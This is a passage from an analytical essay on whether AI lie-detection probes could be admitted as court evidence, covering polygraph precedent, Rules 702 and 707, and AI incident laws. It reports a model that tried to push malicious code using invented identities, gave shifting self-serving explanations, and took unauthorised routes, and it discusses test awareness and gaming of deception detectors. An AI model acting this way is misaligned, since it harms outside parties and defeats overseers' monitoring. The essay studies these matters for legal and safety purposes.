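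*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that both assessments found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but differed on why newer models behave better. Anthropic had favoured improved training as the explanation in September. The other explanation is that newer models more often recognise that they are being tested. In the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for the newer Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The institute therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

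Anthropic's own simulation, in September, had found much higher rates for the same newer models, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The rate for Mythos 5 was 82%. That simulation counted a wider range of harmful acts, and its testing software tried to provoke them. Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin in both simulations, but an investigator can't use either one to determine how often a newer model would act this way in ordinary use.

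### Human decisions and outside review

An inquiry that focuses on the model's beliefs can neglect the people who set up the test. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution.

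Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised. The two views are compatible, and the institute's findings support both, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Investigators of the hypothetical break-in would therefore have to establish who connected the test environment to the internet, whatever they concluded about the model.

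Both organisations arranged a review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's agreement covers its four incidents. It gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. The institute is also sharing its transcripts. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents.

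Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of the model's words. Checking the autoencoder and T-lens results would require the model's activations, which outsiders can't compute without the weights.

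## Deciding which reasons for the polygraph limits apply to a model

The judges who excluded lie detector evidence were thinking about human witnesses. Suppose the hacked company in the hypothetical break-in sues the developer and offers a probe reading as evidence that the agent lied when it said it thought the target was a simulation. The developer's lawyers could cite *Scheffer*, *Semrau* and a century of polygraph cases. How much those cases help depends on the reason for each ruling, because only some of those reasons depend on the subject being human.

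### Compulsion and dignity

The best-known American statement about forced lie detector tests is a passing remark in *Schmerber v. California* (1966), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a blood test. After a car crash, police had a hospital doctor take the driver's blood, although the driver refused. Justice William Brennan held that this did not violate the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, which protects people from having to testify or communicate but doesn't stop the state from using their bodies as physical evidence. The alcohol level in the driver's blood did not depend on anything he knew or said.

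Brennan thought lie detectors were harder to classify. They measure the body, but the examiner may be seeking responses that are "essentially testimonial". He wrote that forcing someone to take a test that judges guilt from physiological responses would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment". The court didn't need this remark to decide the case, so it doesn't bind later courts, but Bellin relies on it to argue that nobody can force a defendant to take the test.

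Testing a model for deception looks a lot like what Brennan described. Investigators ask a question and use an internal response, which the model may not control, to work out what it knows. Brennan's remark would apply if the subject were human, but the privilege against self-incrimination belongs to human beings. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice (2019) quoted a trial court's description of the privilege as "a personal one enjoyed only by natural individuals".

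Legal personhood alone would not give AI systems the privilege against self-incrimination, since companies are legal persons and do not have it. *Schmerber* also linked the privilege to the government's respect for the dignity of its citizens. *Legal Personhood*, an online essay series on AI and the Fifth Amendment, points out that American courts pair the right against self-incrimination with a duty to testify when summoned. A model would be an odd candidate for that right as long as no court could compel it to testify.

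The dignity reason is harder to dismiss than the compulsion reason because it depends on whether models have interests that matter morally, which a court can't settle by looking up who holds the privilege. If models do have such interests, some tests might wrong them. Even then, copying the numbers a network computes would be easier to defend than running it through thousands of distressing scenarios. For now, neither reason limits an American investigator who wants to test a model.

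The developer has no privilege against self-incrimination either. Randy Braswell was president of two companies he controlled, and the only other directors were his wife and mother. When a federal grand jury demanded the companies' books, he argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988) rejected the argument by five votes to four. A company, however small, can't refuse to produce its records on this ground, and neither can the person who keeps them.

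An AI developer's logs, weights and saved activations are also company records, so a grand jury could demand them even if they would incriminate the engineer in charge of them. However, prosecutors may not use the engineer's act of handing them over as evidence against that engineer. *Braswell* concerned existing records. If an investigator instead wanted the company to run the agent again and record new activations, the company could object to the cost or the risk to its trade secrets, but probably not on grounds of self-incrimination.

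The rule does not clearly cover everyone. A developer who works alone and has not formed a company could still argue that producing the records amounts to testimony, because by producing them the developer concedes that they exist and are genuine. Appeals courts disagree about whether the rule covers former employees, according to *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025). This would matter if the engineer resigned after the break-in and kept a copy of the logs.

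Users keep their Fifth Amendment privilege, but it does little to protect what they have already typed. Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* explains that investigators can obtain stored chats by subpoena or warrant, though the person who wrote them can still invoke the privilege in court. Investigators should also check whether a test of a model is in effect a test of its user. The emotion vectors in Claude respond to whatever emotion is relevant in the text, including the user's. Reading them to find out whether the user was frightened would be using the model to perform emotion recognition on a person.

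### The jury's role

Meixner (2012) explains in *Liar, Liar, Jury's the Trier?* that courts have hesitated to admit brain-based lie detection partly because they leave witness credibility to the jury. Justice Thomas made the same point in *Scheffer* when he contrasted the polygraph examiner with a fingerprint expert.

A probe reading is more like fingerprint evidence than a polygraph result. Jurors have spent their lives deciding whether to believe other people, but they have no such experience with neural network activations, and a model has no face or voice to observe. The objection that lie detection intrudes on the jury's role was legally weak even for people. No majority joined this part of Thomas's opinion, though Bellin found lower courts citing it as if one had. Thomas also argued only that a rule-maker may choose to protect the jury's role, and Congress has made no such choice for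 civilian federal courts.

The jury's role is a weak reason for keeping out evidence about a model. The developer could reply that the jury doesn't need an expert to decide whether the agent lied. If the logs show that the agent looked up the target's real owner before attacking, jurors can compare this with its later story themselves, and an expert who testifies that a probe gave the same result adds little except authority. That is a good reason to show the jury the logs first, but it doesn't justify excluding a probe reading when the logs don't show whether the agent lied.

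A related rule, Rule 704(b), does protect human defendants. It bars experts in federal criminal trials from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. The Ninth Circuit has used it to exclude a polygraph question about whether the defendant knew there were drugs in a van. Bellin thinks this is a misreading, because an opinion that someone answered truthfully is not quite an opinion about what they knew at the time. But if the engineer were on trial for a crime that required knowledge, the rule could still bar an examiner from testifying that the engineer truthfully denied knowing about the internet connection. It would not bar an expert's opinion on what the agent knew, because the agent is not the defendant.

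### Hearsay and machine testimony

Bellin's hearsay objection applies only to lie detectors used on people, because federal hearsay law covers only statements made by a person. The law doesn't cover a model's answer or a probe's score.

*Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) illustrates the difference with a border case. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, charged with illegally re-entering the United States, said officers had arrested him on the Mexican side. An officer had entered her GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a marker north of the border. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the marker was a clear assertion about where the arrest took place, and that it would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. But the court held that the hearsay rule did not apply because a program had placed it.

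Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, rejects some lawyers' argument that the programmer is the real speaker and that the hearsay rule therefore still applies. In one case, the technicians who ran a blood-testing machine had only its output, so they could not have said independently whether the blood contained drugs. The lawyers' argument is even weaker for a model whose developers can't predict its output. Human hearsay can still reach the jury through a machine, though. If the agent's report repeats an engineer's message that the test environment was offline, the court must treat that message as the engineer's statement.

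Roth mainly argues that machine output, like testimony, can depend on the credibility of its source. She describes three ways such output can mislead, and each has a counterpart in an inquiry into a model.

- **Falsehood by design.** Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. A machine can also learn to mislead without anyone intending it, like the robots in one experiment that learned to suppress signals which gave away the location of food. A model's innocent explanation might have either origin.
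- **Inarticulateness.** A witness who is "damn sure" may mean 80% sure, while the jury hears 99%. A judge model's confidence score of 8 out of 10 for a lie has the same problem, because it is not an 80% probability of a lie.
- **Analytical error.** A program trained on a few hundred street scenes might conclude that repeated handshakes indicate a drug deal. Several of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake when they responded to a model's instructions instead of to lying.

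Roth would rather test risky machines than exclude them altogether. Courts turned to machines because human witnesses are so fallible, but the hearsay rule relies on oaths, physical confrontation and cross-examination, which don't suit a machine. She proposes that before trial, the opposing side could try the machine with different inputs and see its earlier outputs and, where necessary, its source code. At trial, that side could point to inconsistent outputs or to the bias of the people who built the machine. Judges could also warn jurors about certain machines or require corroborating evidence.

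Some judges have replied that a defendant can't meaningfully confront a machine. In response, Welton (2024) gives defendants and their lawyers practical guidance on how such a confrontation would proceed. In one respect a model is easier to challenge than the absent human speaker the hearsay rule addresses, because the opposing side can question it again. Mythos 5's answers changed over the course of a single run, which shows how useful further questioning would be. A party who read out one of the denials should have to let the jury hear about the rest.

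The hearsay rule therefore doesn't keep out a reading from a model, but the worry behind the rule, that nobody has tested the source, still fully applies. Roth's later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, argues that the federal rules give litigants too few ways to challenge sources they can't cross-examine. A court that admitted a model's account merely because it isn't hearsay would be relying on such a gap in the rules.

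### When a model's account of itself is evidence

Challenging a model's answers is worthwhile only if the answers depend on the state they describe. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examined where models get their statements about their own minds. It used small models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, because their developers had published the training data and saved copies from different stages of training.

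The phrase "As an AI language model, I don't have…" appeared about 0.3 times per billion tokens in one collection of text used to first train models to predict words, and never in another. In the much smaller set of example conversations used to train one model as an assistant, it appeared 2,664 times per billion tokens. After that training, the model was about 200 times as likely as before to complete the phrase with "feelings".

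The finished assistant claimed to be conscious in 8% of its answers when asked directly and in 76% when told to set aside its guidelines. Šekrst concludes that neither the claims nor the denials are evidence about consciousness. A court therefore could not settle the dignity question by asking the model.

Šekrst borrows the term "admissibility" from the courtroom and proposes three conditions that a model's report about its inner states must meet before it counts as evidence of them:

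1. The answer stays the same when the wording changes but the question does not, even if the new wording assumes the opposite answer.
2. The "I" in the answer refers to the system itself, not to a character it is playing.
3. Either training did not install that form of answer as the model's default, or the answer demonstrably depends on an internal state.

The second half of the last condition requires researchers to identify the internal state by something other than the model's tendency to give that answer. They must then show that changing the state, while keeping the prompt the same, changes the answer. Other researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that alters its claims to be conscious, but they found it by comparing answers that claimed consciousness with answers that denied it. Šekrst objects that this direction may represent only the model's disposition to claim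 or deny consciousness.

These conditions are not legal rules, and Šekrst did not study beliefs about a task. Still, an investigator can apply them to the agent's claim that it thought the target was a simulation. Developers are unlikely to have trained that claim as a stock reply, so it may meet the third condition more easily than a denial of consciousness would. The first condition is harder to meet, because Mythos 5 acknowledged harm more often in response to the same question when Anthropic promised that operators would not read its answer. The changes during the run are less damaging, because Šekrst allows an answer to change when the underlying state has changed.

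Anthropic's internal evidence would also be problematic because the T-lens identifies a state like doubt by what the model tends to write, not by anything independent of its words. A stronger experiment would start from behaviour. Investigators could look for an internal difference between runs in which the model treats a system as real, by asking permission or staying within its limits, and runs in which it doesn't. They would then alter that difference without changing the prompt and check whether the model's account of its target also changed.

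Requiring all this before anyone may look at a model's explanation would be excessive. Human witnesses also give different answers to differently worded questions, and courts hear them anyway. Šekrst replies that human reports have earned some trust because independent evidence shows that they generally depend on people's inner states. Where they don't, Šekrst says, courts and psychologists should distrust them too. The conditions make most sense when somebody offers a model's explanation as proof of what it believed. An investigator who only uses the explanation to decide which log to open next doesn't need to meet them.

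### Unreliability and gaming

Leonetti (2017) notes that uncertain reliability and the countermeasures people use to beat the test have been lasting problems for the polygraph in court. Both are hard to resolve because nobody can repeat the experiment. An engineer who has taken the test once knows the questions, and an examiner cannot return the engineer to the time before the break-in and change one fact.

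With a model, investigators can do almost exactly that. In the case of Mythos 5, investigators learned more from Anthropic's re-runs with edited evidence than from the model's own explanation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), an article about how courts oversee government agencies, suggests that research into the internals of AI systems may eventually allow kinds of verification that are impossible with human officials, but calls this possibility speculative.

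Being able to test a model many times has not so far produced a dependable lie detector. Repetition removes random error, but it doesn't correct a probe that measures obedience instead of honesty. Investigators also need statements they know to be lies to measure the error rate, and these are at least as scarce for models as for people.

Training can also make a detector less reliable, in a way that has no equivalent with the polygraph. A person's countermeasures affect only that person's chart, but training changes the network that the detector reads in every copy of the model, even if nobody intends to defeat the detector. For example, the "did you lie?" probe did worse on models trained to hide a belief than on a model prompted to hide it. A probe that worked on an earlier version of a model may therefore fail after further training.

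The developer's position makes this worse, because the developer may have trained the model, built the probe, chosen the examples and set the threshold, and it decides which results to publish. Volkswagen's engineers similarly controlled both the car and the software that reported its emissions. Bias can also be unintentional. Roth cites compliance software whose design favoured the companies using it, and notes that two expert programs have produced different conclusions from the same scientific evidence.

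The ability to repeat a test also makes selective reporting easier. Suppose a detector misses 20% of lies, like the polygraph in the National Research Council's example, and wrongly flags 16% of honest answers. If the developer asks a lying model the same question in ten different ways and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 89%. For an honest model it is almost 100%. The developer can then publish a pass whether or not the model lied, so the pass is almost worthless as evidence. In practice the errors would overlap, so the developer might need more attempts, but these would take little effort.

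A court can do more about this than about private polygraph tests, because it can demand the complete list of runs and let the other side repeat them. New Jersey's Supreme Court faced a similar problem with a breath-alcohol machine, the Alcotest 7110. Experts who reviewed the source code called the device "generally scientifically reliable" but found technical shortcomings, and the court required changes to the program. A developer would have to hand over the model's weights and the examples used to train the probe as well as the source code, since the probe's behaviour depends on all three.

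Today's detectors are unreliable enough that their readings shouldn't count as proof that a model lied, though experiments could weaken this objection in a way they never could for the polygraph. Gaming the test is a more serious concern for models than for people while the developer controls it. Outsiders could address much of this concern if they had the weights, the detector and a full record of the runs.

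### Side disputes and undue weight

The side disputes that Thomas feared could take longer with a probe than with a polygraph, because the parties could argue about the training examples, the threshold, the layer of the network and what the model believed. But they could settle some of these disputes before trial by rerunning the test together, whereas nobody can rerun an interview with a frightened suspect. Unless the judge makes the parties do this before trial, the objection applies to models at least as much as to people.

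Researchers can test whether jurors give lie detector evidence too much weight. According to Bellin, a 1994 review by Ronald Simon summarised studies suggesting that jurors do not give polygraph testimony too much weight. A year later, a federal judge in New Mexico relied on similar research to find that juries are "cautious and careful" with such evidence, and he admitted a defendant's polygraph test.

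Bellin considers this debate mostly unhelpful because there is no objective measure of how much weight a juror should give a lie detector. That is true at a trial where the experts dispute the error rate. But in an experiment, the researcher can tell mock jurors how often the test fails and compare their change in confidence with the change that the likelihood ratio justifies. If a test with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves jurors from 50% to 90% confidence, they have given it too much weight, because their confidence should have risen only to 67%.

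The polygraph studies are a poor guide to how jurors would treat readings from a model. Jurors in those studies judged a familiar device with a reputation for being beatable, and a lawyer could question its examiner. A chart of a network's activations has no such reputation. Roth, in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, warns that people can overlook errors in algorithmic tools because the tools appear objective and their workings are hidden. Jurors might think that a probe reads the model's mind directly, or they might distrust anything to do with AI. Simon's review can't show which is more likely. The risk that jurors will give a reading undue weight is therefore a reason to present it carefully, with its error rate, but it is too speculative to justify a ban.

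### How accurate is accurate enough?

All of these verdicts assume that a detector must meet some standard of reliability before a court may use it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that the standard should depend on what the evidence is for. Scientists set an acceptable error rate for the purposes of science, and he saw no reason for the law to adopt it automatically.

In a talk described in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Schauer*, Schauer took 60% as a conservative estimate of the accuracy of brain-scan lie detection. He would not convict anyone on that basis alone, but he thought it could be enough to raise a reasonable doubt. Judge Jed Rakoff, discussing Schauer's work in *Fred Schauer* (2026), compares the disputed scans with the unreliable judgments people make from a witness's demeanour. A court that excludes the scan still has to decide whom to believe,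 usually by a worse method. *Schauer on (fMRI) Lie Detection in the Law (Part Two)* (2012) describes Schauer's position as unusual in the debate over brain scans.

Many neuroscientists replied that flawed research has no place in court. Schauer accepted that the studies were weak but denied that scientific standards settle the legal question. Farah (2014) counted at least three attempts to introduce brain-scan lie-detection evidence in American courts since 2010. Owen Jones, who attended the *Semrau* hearing, and Francis Shen objected more specifically that researchers had mostly compared groups of volunteers, and that an average difference between groups doesn't show whether one defendant is lying. Jones and Shen concluded that better science might make brain scans admissible for new purposes, but that lie detection was not ready.

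A test with 60% accuracy is also weaker evidence than Schauer suggested. If a test is right 60% of the time about both liars and honest people, a pass multiplies the odds of guilt by 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67. If the other evidence makes guilt 95% likely, a pass lowers that only to about 93%. A pass might change the outcome of a very close case, but it would rarely create a reasonable doubt by itself.

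His general point still holds. A reading can be too weak to prove that the agent lied and still be good enough to decide which of ten thousand transcripts a person reads first. But officials may lower the standard for whichever use suits them. Roth (2016), in *Trial by Machine*, notes that American prosecutors attack the polygraph at trial, where defendants usually offer it, but routinely use it when they seek to revoke someone's probation. Schauer, by contrast, would have relaxed the standard for people trying to show their innocence. A developer could be as selective as the prosecutors, citing a weak probe to clear its model and dismissing the same probe when it flags a lie. Whoever sets the standard should do so for each use before seeing the result.

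### The reasons compared

The table applies each reason to the three possible subjects under American law.

| Reason | Employee | User | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion and dignity | Strong against the government; statutes restrict private employers | Protects the user in court, but not stored chats | No protection at present for the model or a developer that is a company |
| Jury's role | Some courts accept it | Some courts may accept it | Weak, because jurors can't read activations themselves |
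| Hearsay | Obstructs a pass offered in the employee's favour | Obstructs a pass offered in the user's favour | Rule does not apply, but the other side still needs to test the source |
| Unreliability | Strong; error rate in real cases is unknown | Strong, especially for recordings unlike the training data | Strong today; re-runs and experiments could reduce it |
| Gaming | Countermeasures and repeated private tests | Misleading messages, though users may not know about the test | Strongest where the developer controls the model, detector and data |
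| Side disputes | Moderate to strong | Moderate to strong | At least as strong, but joint testing before trial could help |
| Undue weight | Doubtful, on the older polygraph studies | Uncertain | Uncertain; polygraph studies are a poor guide |

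## Deciding whether a reading from a model can be used as evidence

The hacked company in the hypothetical break-in could win a lawsuit without proving that the agent lied. In a negligence claim, it has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. An internet connection that nobody checked is evidence of carelessness whether the agent thought its target was real or simulated. Other claims require that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. The defendant must be a person or a company, not a model, and a probe reading from the agent doesn't show what the engineer knew.

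| Claim | Fact to prove | Most direct evidence | Does it matter whether the agent lied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer ran the test carelessly | Network settings, messages, earlier warnings | Rarely |
| Intentional intrusion | A person meant the agent to enter the system, or knew it would | Instructions to the agent, messages | No |
| Misleading public statement | The developer's account of the incident was false | Internal findings compared with the published account | Only if the account covered the agent's beliefs |
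| Failure to report a deceptive model | The model deceived its developer | Logs of the agent's actions | Yes |

A reading can also be relevant even if it is wrong. Suppose the developer's monitoring software had flagged the same model for deception three months earlier and nobody followed up. The hacked company could offer those flags to prove that the developer had a warning. A judge might admit them for that purpose even if the probe is too unreliable to prove a lie, and tell the jury to consider them only as evidence that the developer was warned.

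### Deception in AI incident laws

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is unusual in making a model's deception matter in its own right. Developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A California Assembly summary of the bill lists four kinds:

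1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place, other than in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

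The first three depend on harm, so the model's honesty is irrelevant to them. For the fourth, the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Act limits that term to risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

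The agent's claim that it thought the target was a simulation would probably not qualify, even if it was a lie. The agent would have to be deceiving its developer, not just the hacked company. For example, the false identities that Mythos 5 invented in the UK AI Security Institute's test were meant to deceive an outside software maintainer. The lie would also have to be used to subvert controls or monitoring, which is easier to argue if the developer was questioning the agent to decide whether to keep it running. And one dishonest excuse would seldom show a greater risk of catastrophe.

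The break-in happened during a test, but that would not automatically exempt the developer from the clause. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this test was designed to elicit hacking.

The Act doesn't define "deceptive techniques". If an agent deletes its logs or disguises its traffic, investigators can observe the technique and establish a breach of controls from the records. They need a lie detector only if the alleged deception consists of what the agent said about its own beliefs.

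Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the reporting deadline as 15 days after discovery, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. Anthropic took almost six weeks to withdraw its first conclusion about what its models had believed. A developer that waited for a firm finding on its model's honesty would therefore miss the deadline. It should instead report once it has a reasonable suspicion and label any reading as preliminary. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the hacked company would have to seek the developer's copy through the courts.

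SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might have trouble using that exception if it relied on a probe it knew to be weak when it announced that its model had been sincere.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The bill legislators first passed did not mention deception. It defined safety incidents to include a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if either provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so a developer needs to check the amended definition.

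The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the Commission's AI Office. This duty applies whether an agent caused the harm through a sincere mistake or a deliberate lie.

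### Applying Rule 702 to a probe reading

Suppose the agent's honesty does matter, and the hacked company gets access to the model's weights by court order and hires an expert. The expert recomputes the activations behind the agent's answer, "I thought the target was a simulation", runs a linear probe on them and gets a score above the threshold for a lie. In federal court, the company must show that the expert's testimony more likely than not meets each requirement of Rule 702.

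The testimony must first help the jury decide something in dispute. If the issue is whether the agent thought the target was real, a probe trained to detect disobedience or role-play doesn't measure that. A reading would also add little if the logs already settled the issue.

The expert also needs sufficient facts or data. These include the exact version of the model, the system prompt and everything else in the model's context when it answered, since a different text would produce different activations. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, collected recent cases in which this kind of record was missing. In a New York trust dispute, *Matter of Weber*, an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had typed. The court tried Copilot itself, got a different figure each time from the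 same prompt, and rejected the calculation.

The third requirement is a reliable method, and the *Daubert* considerations of testing, error rates and standards apply mostly to this requirement. Legal scholars disagree about whether a method can qualify if nobody can explain its results. In an article that the committee summarised, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito describe software that learned to identify pictures of horses by a copyright tag in the corner. Another program told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Jurs and DeVito would require an expert to trace how the system reached its conclusion, a rule that would exclude most neural networks.

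Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept good independent testing in place of a full explanation. They borrow a question from a standard AI textbook about whether you would rather fly in an untested aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in one that has completed 100 flights but has no explanation. They list lie detection as a possible use of generative AI in court, but are sceptical because of the field's long history of inflated claims.

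A linear probe falls somewhere between these positions. An expert can show the jury every step of the arithmetic, but not why those particular weights should indicate a lie. The case for using a probe therefore has to rest mostly on testing. Probes are harder to test than aircraft, because anyone can tell whether an aircraft landed safely, while researchers often can't tell whether a model's false answer was a lie. Most of the earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested made the equivalent of the husky mistake, by responding to obedience.

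No agreed standards control how an expert should train a probe, choose the layer or set the threshold, whereas New Mexico has detailed rules for polygraph tests. These detectors also lack general acceptance, since the researchers who build them doubt that the detectors can prove what a model believes.

Finally, the expert must have applied the method reliably to this case. Most tests of probes have used short answers to single questions, but the agent's statement might come at the end of a run with thousands of actions. The expert would also have to show that neither the length of the answer nor any later training of the model had distorted the score.

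On the evidence available in 2026, a judge should probably not admit the reading as proof that the agent lied. Nobody knows the probe's error rate in real cases, which was also true of the brain scans in *Semrau*. The case for admission would be stronger if the probe had been tested on the same model, in similar tasks, with lies confirmed without using it.

### The odds for a flagged transcript

The same reading can be nearly worthless or nearly conclusive, depending on the error rate. A probe detected 73.2% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest statements, according to the corrected figures for the role-play scenarios that Cooney and colleagues re-examined. Its likelihood ratio is 73.2, meaning it was 73.2 times as likely to flag a lie as an honest statement.

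Suppose investigators run this probe on 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. It will flag about 73 of the deceptive transcripts and 999 of the honest ones, so only about 7% of the flagged transcripts are deceptive. But if other evidence had already made deception as likely as not in one particular transcript, a flag from the same probe would raise the probability to about 99%.

An expert who found the transcript by scanning all 100,000 can't quote the 99% figure to the jury, because the starting probability was one in 1,000 and the flag has already raised it to 7%. Only new evidence, such as the logs, can raise it further.

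Even the 7% figure depends on the assumption that the probe works as well on a real incident as it did on role-play. The table gives the results for three sets of assumptions.

| Lies flagged | Honest statements flagged | Likelihood ratio | If 1 in 1,000 is deceptive | If the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 7% | 99% |
| 73.2% | 10% | 7.3 | 0.7% | 88% |
| 65% | 35% | 1.9 | 0.2% | 65% |

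The middle row matters because the 1% false positive rate comes from ordinary replies. An honest agent answering questions about a break-in is writing about deception, hacking and blame, which might set off the probe more often, so investigators can't assume the same rate applies. A small test can't settle the question, because even if the probe flags none of 100 honest denials, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

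The bottom row assumes a sensitivity and specificity of 0.65. A different probe, the one that uses the reply to "did you lie?", had that median balanced accuracy on models trained to lie. At those values, if the agent was as likely to have lied as not before the transcript was flagged, the flag leaves a 35% chance that it was honest.

But a flag can be much stronger evidence from one probe than from another with the same balanced accuracy. A probe that flags 31% of lies and 1% of honest statements also has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, but its likelihood ratio is 31. If a lie and an honest statement were equally likely beforehand, its flag would raise the probability of a lie to 97%. A court therefore needs both error rates, measured at the threshold the expert used.

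### Proposed federal Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies. The developer might instead call a technician who doesn't know how the monitoring dashboard works but tells the jury that it rated the agent's answer as honest. A judge might treat this as a question of authenticity, which has a low standard. The developer would need only enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that the dashboard gives an accurate result.

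Courts have handled comparable evidence in different ways. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman had put an Apple AirTag in an envelope and tracked it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it once before on a letter to her brother, and the appeals court found that test sufficient. In *United States v. Gogic*, a trial judge refused to admit decrypted messages in a drug case because a generic certificate did not show how European police had produced the files.

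*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025), by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, describes a proposed Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. If a witness giving the same conclusion would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702, a court could admit the machine-generated evidence only if it met them too. The first version of the rule exempted simple scientific instruments. The proposal is unrelated to Military Rule 707, the polygraph ban at issue in *Scheffer*, and to New Mexico's Rule 11-707.

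The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Critics attacked the proposal from opposite directions:

- It was too broad. Most commenters objected to the term "machine-generated". According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, shared the concern about breadth.
- It was unnecessary. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant. One submission in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) argued that parties would hardly ever risk offering such technical evidence without an expert.
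- It would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) warned that its wording would let in more unreliable evidence.

Andrea Roth, whose work on machine testimony influenced the debate, rejected the fear that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts, replying that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. *Gafford* supports her. The claim that nobody would offer AI output without an expert is plausible for a probe, whose score means little to a layperson, but less so for a judge model, whose plain-English verdict any employee could read aloud.

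*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) presents a revised draft rule that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as validation studies. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

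The draft's explanatory note is useful for judging a model reading even though it has no legal force. Under the note, courts should consider whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access. If nobody can explain the process, a court should usually find it unreliable unless validation shows a low error rate. Today's probes would have difficulty meeting most of these criteria, especially validation in similar circumstances.

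The note also recommends considering an instruction that jurors should not assume AI evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The 2025 version read "reliable — or unreliable", so the new wording drops the warning against distrusting evidence for the same reason.

On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to seek another round of comment on the revised draft, and in early June its parent committee took no action on the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the October symposium is meant to work out whether the draft rules on AI output and deepfakes are necessary and, if so, how to write them.

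The committee met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, where OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson doubted that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. The meeting produced no rule that litigants can use. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

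The deepfake draft, Rule 901(c), could matter if investigators run a detector on a user's recorded call. A user who said the recording was an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it was. The company would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. The committee has held off on the draft partly because the problem seems rare so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge.

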